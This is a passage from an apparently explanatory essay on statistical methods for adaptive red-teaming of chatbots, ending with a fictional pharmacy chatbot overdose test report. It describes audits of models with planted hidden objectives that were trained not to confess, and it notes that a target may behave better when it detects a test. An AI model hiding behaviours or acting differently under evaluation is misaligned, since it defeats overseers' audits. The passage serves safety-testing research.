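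In practice, testers also re-estimate the kernel's settings as scores come in, and Bull shows that the search may then never converge, for example on a function with long flat stretches. The standard estimate of the scores' variance divides by the number of tests, so it can keep shrinking until the surrogate's uncertainty is far too low for the search to explore. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request in the first thousand tests produces similarly flat scores. Bull suggests using an estimate that doesn't shrink this way and choosing a small share of the tests at random. But no estimate is safe on every function, because there may always be "a spike somewhere we have not yet observed".

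High dimension remains a problem when test results are noisy. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, Wang and colleagues proved a bound for the noisy case that shrinks as n^(−ν/(2ν + d)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of tests and d is the number of coordinates. With ν = 2.5 and 768 coordinates, running ten times as many tests lowers n^(−ν/(2ν + d)) by less than 1%. A finite prompt pool avoids these rates because the tester could in principle test every prompt, but 3,000 tests on a pool of 100,000 prompts still leave 97,000 untested.

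### Why the share of failures is not a prevalence

Suppose that 100 of those 100,000 prompts cause a failure, and the search finds 60 of them in its 3,000 tests. The search's failure rate is 2%, while the pool's is 0.1%. The search's rate mostly reflects how well it chose which prompts to test. *CART* (2026), which describes an adaptive red-teaming system, makes the same point about how the system distributed its tests. It ran most of them on two kinds of failure that kept producing useful variants, and fewer on the kind with the highest failure rate.

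The weights used in weighted sampling can't correct the search's failure rate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) can use them because it draws each test at random with known probabilities. Expected improvement always picks the top-ranked prompt, so every other prompt has zero probability of selection at that step, which no weight can correct. Estimating prevalence still requires replay or a weighted sample.

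Software testers have a related way to judge how much a search has missed. *STADS* (2018) deals with fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. The paper estimates the probability that the next input will reveal something new, such as an unexplored path through the code. In one run, this probability was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. The estimate helps testers decide whether to continue, but it applies to the inputs the fuzzer generates, which may differ greatly from those of users.

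### How much a clean result proves

A clean result is still some evidence of safety, and Kaur calculates how much. Suppose an unsafe model fails on a share p₁ of prompts and an acceptable one on a smaller share p₀. The probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p₁)ⁿ for the unsafe model and (1 − p₀)ⁿ for the acceptable one. The ratio of the two,

Λ = ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ,

is the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe. A factor of 1 means no evidence at all.

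AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a result with no failures gives Λ = 0.77, which lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives Λ = 0.07, which is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. At those rates, a result with one failure would still favour the acceptable model, because we would expect 2.6 failures from it and 5.2 from the unsafe one. When the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, reducing the odds that the model is unsafe tenfold takes 458 prompts without a failure for an unsafe rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% and 46,049 for 0.01%.

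These figures assume independent tests. In an adaptive search, each prompt depends on earlier scores, so Kaur counts the whole search as one trial. Let q₁ be the chance that the search finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. If the tester runs n searches, each from a fresh start, and none finds harm, the factor is ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ.

| q₁ | q₀ | Clean searches | Factor |
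|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Any number | 1 |

Kaur chose these rates for illustration. One clean search of the first kind provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. In the last row, the search finds harm just as often in acceptable models as in unsafe ones, perhaps because it exploits its grader, so a clean result doesn't help the tester tell which kind of model they have.

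A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by embeddings, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the users' messages. Some of this gap is expected because ordinary messages cover so many subjects that they probably aren't very similar to each other either. By two other measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the users' messages.

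Kaur adds that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, so the benchmarks could be far from ordinary messages and still be close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this.

### Calibrating the search on planted faults

To use Kaur's formula, the tester needs values for q₁ and q₀, which theory does not provide. Vazquez and Bect concluded in 2011 that the only way to judge a particular search algorithm was to try it on simulated problems. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to plant known faults in copies of the model and count how many the search finds.

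Researchers have tested other kinds of audit on models with planted problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective, and three teams found it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a red-teaming agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. A second agent audited a model with the same hidden objective that the human teams had looked for. It found the objective in 13% of attempts when working alone and 42% when many copies pooled their findings.

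In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and was then trained more strongly not to confess. A tester who calibrates on one kind of planted fault could therefore be badly overconfident about others.

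The success rates of these audits don't carry over, because the audits had to name a hidden behaviour rather than find the worst realistic prompt. The tester therefore has to plant suitable faults in copies of the model, such as a dangerous dose that appears only when a parent mentions vomiting and a second syrup, and run the complete search on each copy. The share of faults found estimates q₁. Running the same search on copies without planted faults, which people have checked as far as possible, estimates q₀. Planting faults of several sizes would also show how small a failure region the search can still find.

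Planted faults are imperfect substitutes for real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow extra training may make a model easier to audit than one whose problems arose more diffusely. Kaur adds that q₁ will be too high if the real target behaves better when it detects a test.

Repeated searches may also be less independent than the formula assumes. With ordinary chat, the agent in *AuditBench* identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17. If a search misses some kinds of fault almost every time, five clean searches provide little more evidence about those faults than one does.

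### A completed report

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm measure reported with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of tests. A report of a search should include more than these two counts. It should also include the instructions used, because *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing them changed which attacks an automated system produced and which harms it found.

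In this fictional case, a pharmacy chain tests its chatbot in November 2026.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and harm | Version 3, with its live instructions and tools; telling a parent to give a child more than twice the safe dose |
| Logs and dates | 1.2 million conversations, January to September 2026; one copy of each template, at most five conversations per user |
| Region rule | Rewrites of the last user message that pass a nearest-neighbour threshold; fitted on January to July, with the threshold set on August to exclude 0.1% |
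| Coverage | Excludes 16 of 10,000 September prompts (0.16%): 11 of 9,000 in English and 5 of 1,000 in Spanish |
| Budget | 3,000 responses, fixed in advance: 300 to random starting prompts, 2,400 during the search, 300 to retest finalists |
| Surrogate | Gaussian process on embeddings; Matérn kernel with one length-scale and a term for jumps between wordings |
| Choice of tests | Noisy expected improvement, with one prompt in ten chosen at random |
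| Grader | A language model that answers one factual question about the dose; its instructions and those for rewriting prompts are attached |
| Raw failures | 162 of 2,700 responses (6.0%) |
| Confirmed failures | 81 of the 162, according to pharmacists (3.0% of responses); 1 more in a sample of 200 unflagged responses |
| Finalists | Overdoses in 50 new responses each: 19, 14, 9, 6, 2 and 0, all confirmed by pharmacists |
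| Realism | 8 of 10 readers thought a parent might send the worst prompt |
| Tighter region (excludes 1%) | New search, same budget: worst prompt fails 11 times in 50; 9 of 10 readers find it realistic |
| Looser region (excludes 0.01%) | New search, same budget: worst prompt fails 31 times in 50; 2 of 10 readers find it realistic |
| Random choice, same budget | 1 confirmed failure in 2,700 responses; worst prompt fails 3 times in 50 |
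| Calibration | Finds 7 of 10 planted faults; reports a failure in 1 of 10 copies without one |
| Claim | At least one realistic prompt leads to an overdose recommendation at least 20% of the time |

The chain can be more than 95% confident that the worst finalist's true rate is at least 20%. This is lower than the measured 38% because it allows for that finalist having been picked as the highest of six. The result doesn't show how many parents receive the advice or that no worse prompt exists.

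The highest failure rate rises from 22% to 62% as the region widens, so the boundary matters here as it did for the fuel rods. Most readers rejected the prompt that produced the 62% rate, so the chain shouldn't present it as a credible worst case, but the failure also appears in the tighter region. The surrogate was worth using, since the search found 81 confirmed failures and random choice found one with the same number of responses.

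Suppose the chain repairs the chatbot and runs the search again without confirming any failures. If the calibration still applies, this result multiplies the odds of a remaining fault by (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.33, which turns even odds into a 25% chance. If the true detection rate is 35% rather than 70%, the factor is 0.72 and the chance is 42%. The chain could fairly report that one search, which had found 7 of 10 planted faults, found no overdose advice in the repaired version, but not that the chatbot no longer gives such advice.
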